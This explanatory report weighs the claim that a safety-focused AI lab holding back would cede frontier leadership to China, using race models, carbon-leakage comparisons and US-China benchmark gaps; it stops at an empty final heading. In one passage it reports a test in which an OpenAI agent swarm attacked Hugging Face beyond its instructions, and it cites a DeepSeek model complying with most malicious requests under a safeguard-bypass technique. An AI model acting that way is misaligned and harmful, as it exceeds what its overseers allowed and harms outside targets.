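# The argument that a Western safety lab's restraint would hand its place to China

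## What the argument claims and who makes it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A few companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The Chinese companies named most often are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance. All of these companies depend on compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train, test and run models. The American government restricts sales of the best chips to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

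A safety-focused lab builds frontier models and gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for doing so. Anthropic is the usual example. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, its founders were OpenAI researchers who left because OpenAI's pace of progress alarmed them. They then started Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI at the frontier.

People who warn about a technology while building it should explain why, and a common explanation is that if their lab held back, Chinese developers would take its place. On this view, those developers answer to an authoritarian government and may take less care, so the lab does better to keep building. "Holding back" can mean never entering the field, leaving it, pausing, slowing down, or delaying releases, and these choices may have different effects abroad. For example, a lab that delays a release can still use the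 model for research, unlike a lab that has shut down.

### Whose place, and who takes it

The argument changes a good deal depending on whether the "place" at the frontier belongs to a company or a country.

The company slot is the assumption that the number of frontier companies is fixed, so another company replaces any lab that leaves. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the businesses that pay for Claude would still want a model to write their code. Most would presumably switch to OpenAI or Google, and investors and engineers might well follow. In that case, Anthropic's place would go to another American company rather than a Chinese one.

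The national slot is the assumption that some country will always hold a given place at the frontier, so Western restraint passes that place to China. If Congress banned large training runs throughout the United States, no American company could pick up the work, and DeepSeek or Alibaba might eventually have the best models in the world if they carried on.

People who defend a single lab's decision to keep building argue that its exit would lead to a national loss. This assumes that American competitors would not fill the gap, an assumption they often leave unstated. Figures that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in early 2025 make it look hard to defend. He told ChinaTalk, after DeepSeek's releases that winter, that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, compared with one in China. On those figures, another American lab was the most likely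 to replace one that left.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The lab's restraint lowers the American frontier.
2. Other American labs do not make up the loss.
3. Chinese developers gain capability or rank as a result.
4. That outcome is worse than the outcome in which the lab keeps building.
5. No cheaper means would prevent it.

Therefore the lab should keep building.

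Premise 1 is less trivial than it looks, because a lab that trails its American rivals could close without moving the frontier, at least at first. Measurements of the gap are relevant here, especially counts of how many American labs are ahead of the best Chinese one. Those counts are also relevant to premise 2, as is the record of what happened when a company withdrew or held something back. Premise 2 concerns the domestic replacement share, *r*, which is the fraction of a departing lab's contribution to its country's frontier that other labs in the country replace. If *r* is 1, the American frontier ends up where it would have been if the lab had stayed.

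Premise 3 depends on the foreign response, *k*, which is how much Chinese capability rises for each unit by which Western capability falls. It could be zero, or positive if Chinese firms won the customers and talent that Americans gave up. It could also be negative, because Chinese developers learn from American models and a weaker American frontier would leave them less to learn from. They learn partly through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Formal models of races, estimates of Chinese dependence on American work, projections of a slowdown, and Chinese statements and conduct are all relevant to *k*.

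A little arithmetic shows how the first three premises fit together. Let *c* be the lab's contribution to the American frontier, in months of progress, and let *L* be the lead, the time by which the best American models precede Chinese models of equal capability. When the lab leaves, its American rivals make up *rc*, so the American frontier falls by (1 − *r*)*c*. Chinese capability changes by *k*(1 − *r*)*c*. China takes first place only if

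(1 + *k*)(1 − *r*)*c* > *L*.

In an invented example, the lab contributes four months to a six-month lead, its rivals make up three quarters of that contribution if it withdraws, and Chinese capability does not respond. The lead then shrinks to five months. If domestic rivals made up none of the loss, it would shrink to two. China remains second in both cases. This is a snapshot, and a defender can fairly reply that a lab forgoes its contribution again every year it stays out, so *c* grows unless rivals expand to match. But the formula shows why evidence about a national slowdown cannot simply stand in for evidence about one lab. When the whole American industry slows together, no domestic rival is left to compensate, so *r* is zero and *c* is everything the industry would have added.

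Premise 4 combines a forecast with a value judgement. It weighs what the Chinese government and Chinese companies would do with a gain against the danger the lab adds by building AI itself, and measuring the gap cannot settle it.

Premise 5 gets less attention than it should, and the best reason to doubt it comes from Anthropic. *2028* asks American policymakers to close the gaps in chip controls (smuggled chips, Chinese use of data centres abroad, sales of chipmaking equipment), punish and deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act on chips and distillation. These measures require a strong American industry, but not obviously any particular company in it. If they work as well as Anthropic hopes, they would keep China behind with fewer drawbacks than having one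 more safety-focused lab race at the frontier. A defender could answer that governments may not adopt them, or that a safety-focused lab can argue for them in Washington. The second answer is a different argument for building, based on influence.

### First place and total capability

"Taking the place" is also ambiguous in another way. A person who says that China would "take" an American lab's place may mean only that China would move up the ranking, or may mean that Chinese developers would build what the American lab would have built. The first claim is true by definition once the Americans have fallen far enough, because somebody always ranks first. If every American model vanished, a Chinese model would be the best in the world without having improved. The second claim needs evidence, because the total amount of capability in the world isn't fixed. One lab's exit might leave that total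 almost unchanged, or lower it, or lower it in both countries at once.

Whether a Chinese lab's rank or the absolute capability of its models matters depends on the harm one fears. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find and chain together software vulnerabilities on its own. *2028* points out that if a Chinese lab had reached that level before any American one, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used the model against American infrastructure. This harm depends on who gets the model first, since defenders with the same model could have patched the vulnerabilities before they were exploited. For automated censorship and surveillance at home, a government needs only a model that is good enough, so the existence of a better American model makes little difference.

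The outcome Anthropic says it fears is closer to the second kind than its rhetoric suggests. In the paper's introduction, Anthropic warns of Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind and slightly less capable. The damage comes from faster adoption by Chinese industry and the Chinese military, and from cheap exports. The paper also describes a continuing contest over the models' intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience, and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line.

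In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard challenges Amodei. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it means to lead: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long? He also asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, when war depends so much on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. The usual reply is that if AI systems start improving themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could be an enormous gap in ability. If progress stays closer to its ordinary pace, Bauschard's questions are hard to dismiss.

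### From the free world to the single lab

People made versions of the national argument before today's AI companies became prominent. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips and expertise partly out of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would gain irreversible dominance.

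The fullest early statement is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world must prevail," expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give a decisive military advantage. He compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, and thought even a few months might be enough during a rapid burst of AI self-improvement. He argued that China could compete by building more power and data centres than the United States and by stealing algorithms from American labs, which he thought guarded their secrets very badly.

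Aschenbrenner writes throughout about a country or an alliance of democracies. His remedy for the Chinese threat is to lock down security at the labs, and he does not discuss what would happen if one of them shut. He wants a lead partly because it would allow restraint at the right moment. He argues that a country two years ahead could "cash in" some of its margin, for instance by delaying six months during the most dangerous period to check that its systems are safe, while a country two months ahead would have no margin and would race. He dismisses a treaty with China as fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily, so he sees the lead as nearly the only source of time for safety work.

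Amodei has moved between the national claim and something closer to a claim about companies. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the national claim. It calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable because, if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's flat assertion that others will go ahead regardless. He shares Amodei's support for export controls but thinks that treating China so aggressively as an adversary makes good outcomes less likely.

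*2028*, which Anthropic published on 14 May, makes its case entirely in terms of countries. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead, China gets comparable abilities only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time between to set rules. In the scenario it fears, a close race pushes companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are already less careful. It cites a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model, under a common technique for getting round safeguards, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. All of this supports the view that a Chinese lead would be bad. But the paper does not consider what would happen if Anthropic alone left the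 field, and its two scenarios depend on decisions made by policymakers.

A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He also called for a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block the release of dangerous models. He evidently did not think that every legal restriction on American companies would give China the lead.

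That June, Anthropic also warned in *When AI Builds Itself*, a publication on AI systems that help develop their successors, that one company stopping alone would let its rivals overtake it. This warning is the closest Anthropic's public statements that year came to premise 1, but it doesn't specify which rivals.

The change to Anthropic's pause pledge also reflects a concern about losing its place to another company, whatever that company's country. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. As Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor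 could be OpenAI or Google as well as DeepSeek. To justify continued development on this ground, Anthropic would have to show that it is better to have Anthropic in that position than the next American lab. That may be true, but it doesn't depend on the nature of the Chinese government.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published on 12 September 2026, set off the present dispute. In it, Amodei describes a dilemma that he and his co-founders had faced since Anthropic's beginning. Building too fast is reckless, he writes, while not building deprives people of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He does not specify who is not building. Because the sentence appears in an account of why Anthropic exists, it reads as a claim about Anthropic. On that reading, it has the gap that premise 2 is supposed to fill, because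 OpenAI and Google would still have been building AI if Anthropic's founders had stayed out in 2021. The claim is much easier to defend if it is about the democracies as a whole, but then it does little to show that Anthropic in particular had to exist.

The rest of the essay argues for going slower. Amodei saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, hitting targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum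 speed without halting it, so that companies have time to align and safeguard their models and outsiders have time to confirm that they have. He now thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and training processes and report incidents.
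2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the embedded evaluators at once, whatever others did, but that step does not by itself oblige the company to build anything later than it otherwise would. The limits on speed come with coordination among the democracies, which is constrained by competition with China. Amodei promises that the United States can take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown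 must not let Beijing overtake, and that he pairs it with limits on chips and chipmaking equipment and with measures against model theft and distillation. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he acknowledges the American lead limits how far the democracies can pace among themselves. Amodei therefore treats the lead much as Aschenbrenner did, as time the leader can use for safety. People who hold this view and people who oppose any slowdown disagree partly about how much time the lead provides.

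### The reaction in Washington

The Trump administration had settled on its answer before Amodei's essay appeared. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). He made that remark four days before the essay appeared, though people have since cited it as a reply to Amodei. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

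President Trump responded to the essay in Ireland on 13 September, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, saying "China will overlap us", though he also wanted some guardrails and a meeting with industry leaders (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). The commentator Leavy took the president's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

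Trump, Bessent and Johnson were all talking about the country as a whole. None of them claimed that China would gain if one company slowed down by itself. A moratorium or a law binds every American lab, so in arguments against either, the assumption that China would take the United States' place is at least the right one to debate.

Others rejected the inference even when it was applied to the whole country. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted prompt action so that development could slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. In *America First*, an essay from around August, mtslive had already asked whether the United States could pace its development alone. If only one country can produce a frontier model, mtslive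 points out, the need for an agreement with China depends on the claim that China would otherwise overtake it, and some people who make that claim play down Chinese progress in other arguments. Washington opened a dialogue with Beijing that autumn on testing models and reporting serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), an account of remarks Bessent made in November.

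David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the reply that bears most directly on a single lab. He told Amodei and Altman that he would support a decision to slow down if the unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that their caution owed as much to fear of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack as to altruism. Sacks did not mention China in the posts that WYSO and the Associated Press quote.

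## What formal models say about one side slowing down

The first three premises are about quantities, and most of the disagreement over them is about the values of *r* and *k*. Under the formula given earlier, a lab that holds back shrinks the lead by (1 − *r*)(1 + *k*)*c*, where *c* is its contribution in months of progress. The formula was devised for this report to keep the premises separate and is not based on a published model. The table shows the reduction in months for a hypothetical lab that contributes ten months of progress.

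| Case | *r* | *k* | American frontier | Chinese frontier | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The national slot in its strongest form | 0 | 1 | −10 | +10 | −20 |
| One lab holds back, rivals replace most of it, China does not respond | 0.8 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| The same, but Chinese progress falls by half as much as American progress | 0.8 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Anyone who says that China would gain everything the United States loses is assuming the value in the top row, where China gains a month for every month the United States gives up. With the values in the other rows, the same ten months of restraint shorten the United States' lead by either two months or one.

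The lead shrinks even when *k* is zero and nobody in China has taken anything over. It stops shrinking only when *k* reaches −1, meaning Chinese progress falls by one month for every month that American progress falls.

The two countries' combined capability falls by (1 − *r*)(1 − *k*)*c*, which is zero in the top row, two months in the middle row and three months in the bottom row. So someone who mainly fears powerful AI, whoever builds it, can welcome a slowdown that someone who mainly fears losing first place would oppose, even if they agree on every number.

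### What could make the Chinese response positive or negative

American restraint could help Chinese developers by freeing up customers, engineers and chips they need. A company in Jakarta that cannot buy the newest American model may pay for a Chinese one, and the revenue can fund research. Engineers who leave an American lab may go to work in China. The argument is weaker for chips, because export controls restrict their sale to China and another American lab would probably buy them first.

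Restraint could also encourage a follower. Economists have modelled research races since around 1980 and have studied how competitors that fall too far behind stop trying, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). If the leader slows, the race may look winnable again and the follower may spend more.

Other effects run the opposite way. Besides having less to copy, a follower may feel less pressure to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that belief in a decisive prize risks a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself alarms the other into doing the same. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American slowdown would give China one less reason to accelerate. And *k*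 could be close to zero, for instance if Chinese labs already build as fast as their chips allow and would do so whatever American labs did.

Economists call two competitors' efforts strategic complements when more effort by one makes more effort worthwhile for the other, so if one eases off, the other does too. Efforts are strategic substitutes when more effort by one makes effort less worthwhile for the other, so if one eases off, the other does more. Complements lower *k* and substitutes raise it. These terms describe only what competitors choose to do, but the foreign response is the net result of those choices and any other effects of the restraint. For example, a Chinese lab might react to American restraint by spending more and still advance more slowly, because it had fewer American models to learn from.

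Fudenberg and Koh show how fear of a shared disaster can make one firm more willing to stop if its rival does. In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each can stop permanently. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, while a firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has already built. If the danger is small compared with the extra profit from advancing, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is large enough, each prefers to stop provided the other does too, which makes their decisions to stop complements.

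The outcome then depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, neither goes past a particular level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they learn slowly enough, there are equilibria (patterns in which each firm's choice is the best reply to the other's) in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Low trust has a similar effect. In one version of the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

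Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the two players might also be the United States and China. That reading supports a negative *k* only if Chinese developers think the danger is high and can see that the Americans have really stopped, which are fairly demanding conditions. The model also builds in some complementarity by assuming that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional return on a firm's own progress. At least two chief executives have described preferences consistent with the high-risk case. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

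### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

The competitors in an older, simpler model cannot stop at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

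A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. In this formula, μ is how much capability counts compared with cutting corners, *e* is enmity, or how bad a team thinks a rival's win would be compared with a catastrophe, and *n* is the number of teams. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If two teams halve theirs to 0.5, both choose complete safety and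 the danger disappears. So in this model, believing that a Chinese success would be about as bad as a catastrophe itself increases the risk.

Disaster is more likely when every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, and it takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from passing it, which is a lot when the two are close. With two teams and the same values as before, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

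This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that better information helps, because Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of how capable a rival is, while Fudenberg and Koh consider knowledge of whether a rival has stopped. Inspectors who could confirm a halt without revealing how good anyone's AI systems were would avoid the problem Armstrong and colleagues describe and still provide the information that helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

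The effect of one team's exit is rather surprising if one comes to the model from the argument about China. Nobody takes the departed team's place. Going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%, because the two that remain can afford more care, and since care lowers a team's score, they also become slower. (There is an exception: when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot, having more teams can be safer.)

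Two assumptions limit how well this model applies to a safety-focused lab. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same preferences, so the exit of a careful team has the same effect as the exit of a reckless one. People who defend Anthropic's AI development would reject that assumption. The authors also treat each team's capability as independent of the others', so a follower loses nothing when there is less to copy from the leader.

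### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a similar conflict but adds time and compute. The model covers three labs during a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

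If one of three competing labs takes a month longer, safety research has more time to accumulate, which usually lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. But a lab deciding whether to wait counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry. It weighs that against the ordinary losses from waiting and a lower chance of winning a commercial prize, which tends to go to whoever arrives early. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With Gan's numbers, the reduction in danger needed to persuade a racing lab to wait is 33 times as large as the reduction needed under one rule for all three labs.

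The racing labs put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, the labs put in 0.06% of their compute, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Only the figures for the common rule are results of the model. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted how strongly the prize motivates labs until racing labs would choose to put half their compute into capability research. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller drop than from 75% to 6%. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

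The case in which only one of the three labs adopts the slow pace is more useful for the argument about a single lab. Its rivals ease off, but only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and by Gan's formula for arrival dates they finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The slower lab delays itself by more than four years and the industry's frontier by about two months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, roughly a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

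Even those two months arise because the rivals choose to slow down. The three labs start level, so when one drops back, the country's best model is as good as before. Premise 1 fails in this setting unless the other labs react.

How rivals react depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. Gan finds that if one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a surviving lab is worth without it, and speed up when it is worth less. This threshold is 0 with two labs, so the rival always slows down. It is 3 with three labs and 15 with five. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize exactly at the threshold of 3, so the others don't respond to a small slowdown. Whether labs' efforts are complements or substitutes therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

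Gan models labs in one country and leaves out foreign ones. The results are about *r*, and they give no value for *k*.

### What spillovers change

In Gan's main case, each lab has its own frontier and learns nothing from the others. He also models the opposite extreme, where every lab publishes its capability findings at once and all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so the prize no longer gives them a reason to hurry. Each lab's research also moves the frontier for everyone, so when a lab weighs the danger its own work adds against the time it saves, the two are in the same proportion as for the whole industry. The labs then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

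This result is surprising because people usually expect openness to speed things up. It holds fully only if labs publish everything immediately. If they publish late or keep some research private, part of the race returns. Gan also says he leaves out the spread of published findings to foreign rivals, so the result does not support the idea that American labs could publish everything and stay ahead of China. It does show that the same lab with the same motives may race or hold back depending on how quickly its discoveries spread.

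Gan puts in a foreign rival in a companion paper. The model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a leading country and a follower, and the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount each month. In addition, diffusion (everything the follower picks up from the leader) closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. In the simplest version,

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*,

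where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap and δ is the fraction that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, and the follower gets less and less from diffusion until it has only *a* left. It therefore needs longer to catch up than the length of the lead suggests. Gan uses a follower six months behind that needs twelve months to draw level with a halted leader.

Those two figures give a value for *k* if both countries were previously moving at the same steady pace. During a twelve-month halt, the leader forgoes twelve months of progress. The follower makes only the six months of progress it needs to draw level, instead of the twelve it would have made otherwise. Over the whole halt, *k* is therefore −0.5, as in the bottom row of the table. On the first day, *k* is about zero because the follower has as much to copy as ever, and *k* becomes more negative as the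 gap closes. So a short delay and a long halt can have different values of *k*, even with the same two countries.

Even with a negative *k*, the leader loses its lead if it halts for long enough. To stay ahead in the long run, it must move at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, that takes about 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5% and puts more compute into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve.

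In the model, if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. The case this makes for pausing first depends on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either finishes the takeoff period. For a two-year joint pause, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 7% if that assumption holds and 79% if each country's danger continues until that country has finished.

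The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of diffusion to fit them. So neither *k* = −0.5 nor the share of progress the follower owes to the leader, initially 81% in this model, is evidence about China. Citing the 81% to show that China depends on American research would be circular. The other models have the same limitation. They can show that the outcome depends on the number of evenly matched labs, the size of the prize, the speed of diffusion and the perceived danger, and sometimes where the tipping points lie, but the values of these factors have to come from observation.

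### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have spent decades trying to measure a very similar quantity, the carbon leakage rate. Carbon leakage is the change in emissions elsewhere that one country's climate policy causes. For example, a steel producer that has to pay for its emissions may lose orders to a foreign competitor that does not. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, so a rate of 30% corresponds to a *k* of 0.3.

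In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) reviewed studies of schemes in which companies buy and sell permits to emit. Across 25 modelling studies, estimates of the leakage rate ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Even the highest estimate is below the full replacement in the top row of the table, though according to one American study in the review, higher coal exports and greater gas production might push the total above 100%. Leakage can be negative because carbon prices encourage cleaner technology, which then spreads to countries without carbon prices. Copying could also make *k* negative in AI, but for a different reason, since restraint would leave followers with less to copy.

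The models did not match the observed data very well. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of what had happened to international trade and found no statistically significant leakage, but they did find that companies shifted investment away from regulated places. Many models rule out this effect by assuming that capital does not move. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used manufacturing data from 49 countries to estimate leakage rates. The median was about 3%, but the mean was 14% because small open economies and industries such as basic metals had much higher rates.

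Several of the observed cases are inside a single country. Power companies in American states with a carbon market imported electricity from gas plants in neighbouring states, and Chinese companies in regional pilot schemes moved emissions to sister companies outside them. These cases are closer to *r* than to *k*. In the modelling studies, the leakage rate fell by nearly five percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. In one study, the estimated leakage from European climate policy through lost competitiveness was 28%, or 3% if China joined.

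The comparison with carbon leakage is imperfect, since a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, while some of the harm people fear from AI depends on who is ahead. But it is still a reason to be wary of confident predictions. *The impact of climate legislation on trade-related carbon emissions, 1997–2017* reports that 30 years of academic analysis have produced little consensus on the size of carbon leakage "or indeed the sign". Those researchers had trade statistics, emissions records and dozens of schemes to compare. No such record exists for frontier AI, so anyone who says confidently that Chinese developers would replace whatever American ones gave up is claiming to know both the sign and the size of the effect without comparable evidence.

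## How far ahead the United States is, and how many of its labs are ahead

People have measured the lead, *L*, more often than any other quantity in the argument. Most of the careful measurements from 2026 fall between four and eight months. They differ mainly in what they test and how they convert scores into time. The gap between American labs is much smaller than the lead. It also matters for a single lab, because it limits how much the country loses when one of them leaves.

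### Tests across many subjects

The best-known estimate of the American lead comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

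The score of any one model is rather uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, runs from about 140 to 153, and the frontier takes almost a year to rise by that much. The average lag is more reliable than the lag of any one model, but an average over three years doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking now.

In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then. CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success rises with θ − δ. It then looks for the values that best fit the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of the scores behind that estimate, next to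 those of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, were:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

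The two models tie on the mathematics competition partly because both get nearly everything right, so a better model could hardly score higher. Public tests are also weaker evidence because their problems can end up in a model's training data. The gap is wide on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, which are not public.

Developers also choose which results to publish. According to CAISI, V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. But DeepSeek's own technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts the model three to six months behind. So the estimates for this model range from two months to eight. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

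CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a slightly smaller gap that July, of six months. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

### Cyberattacks

The gap has been narrower in cyber work. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind closed models. Developers release the parameters of open-weight models for anyone to download and modify, but keep those of closed models private. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown open-weight models six to ten months behind.

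The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has few such simulations. It also warns that it probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, and that its figures don't predict how quickly open models will match the large jump that two American models made in April 2026.

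### The summer of Kimi K3

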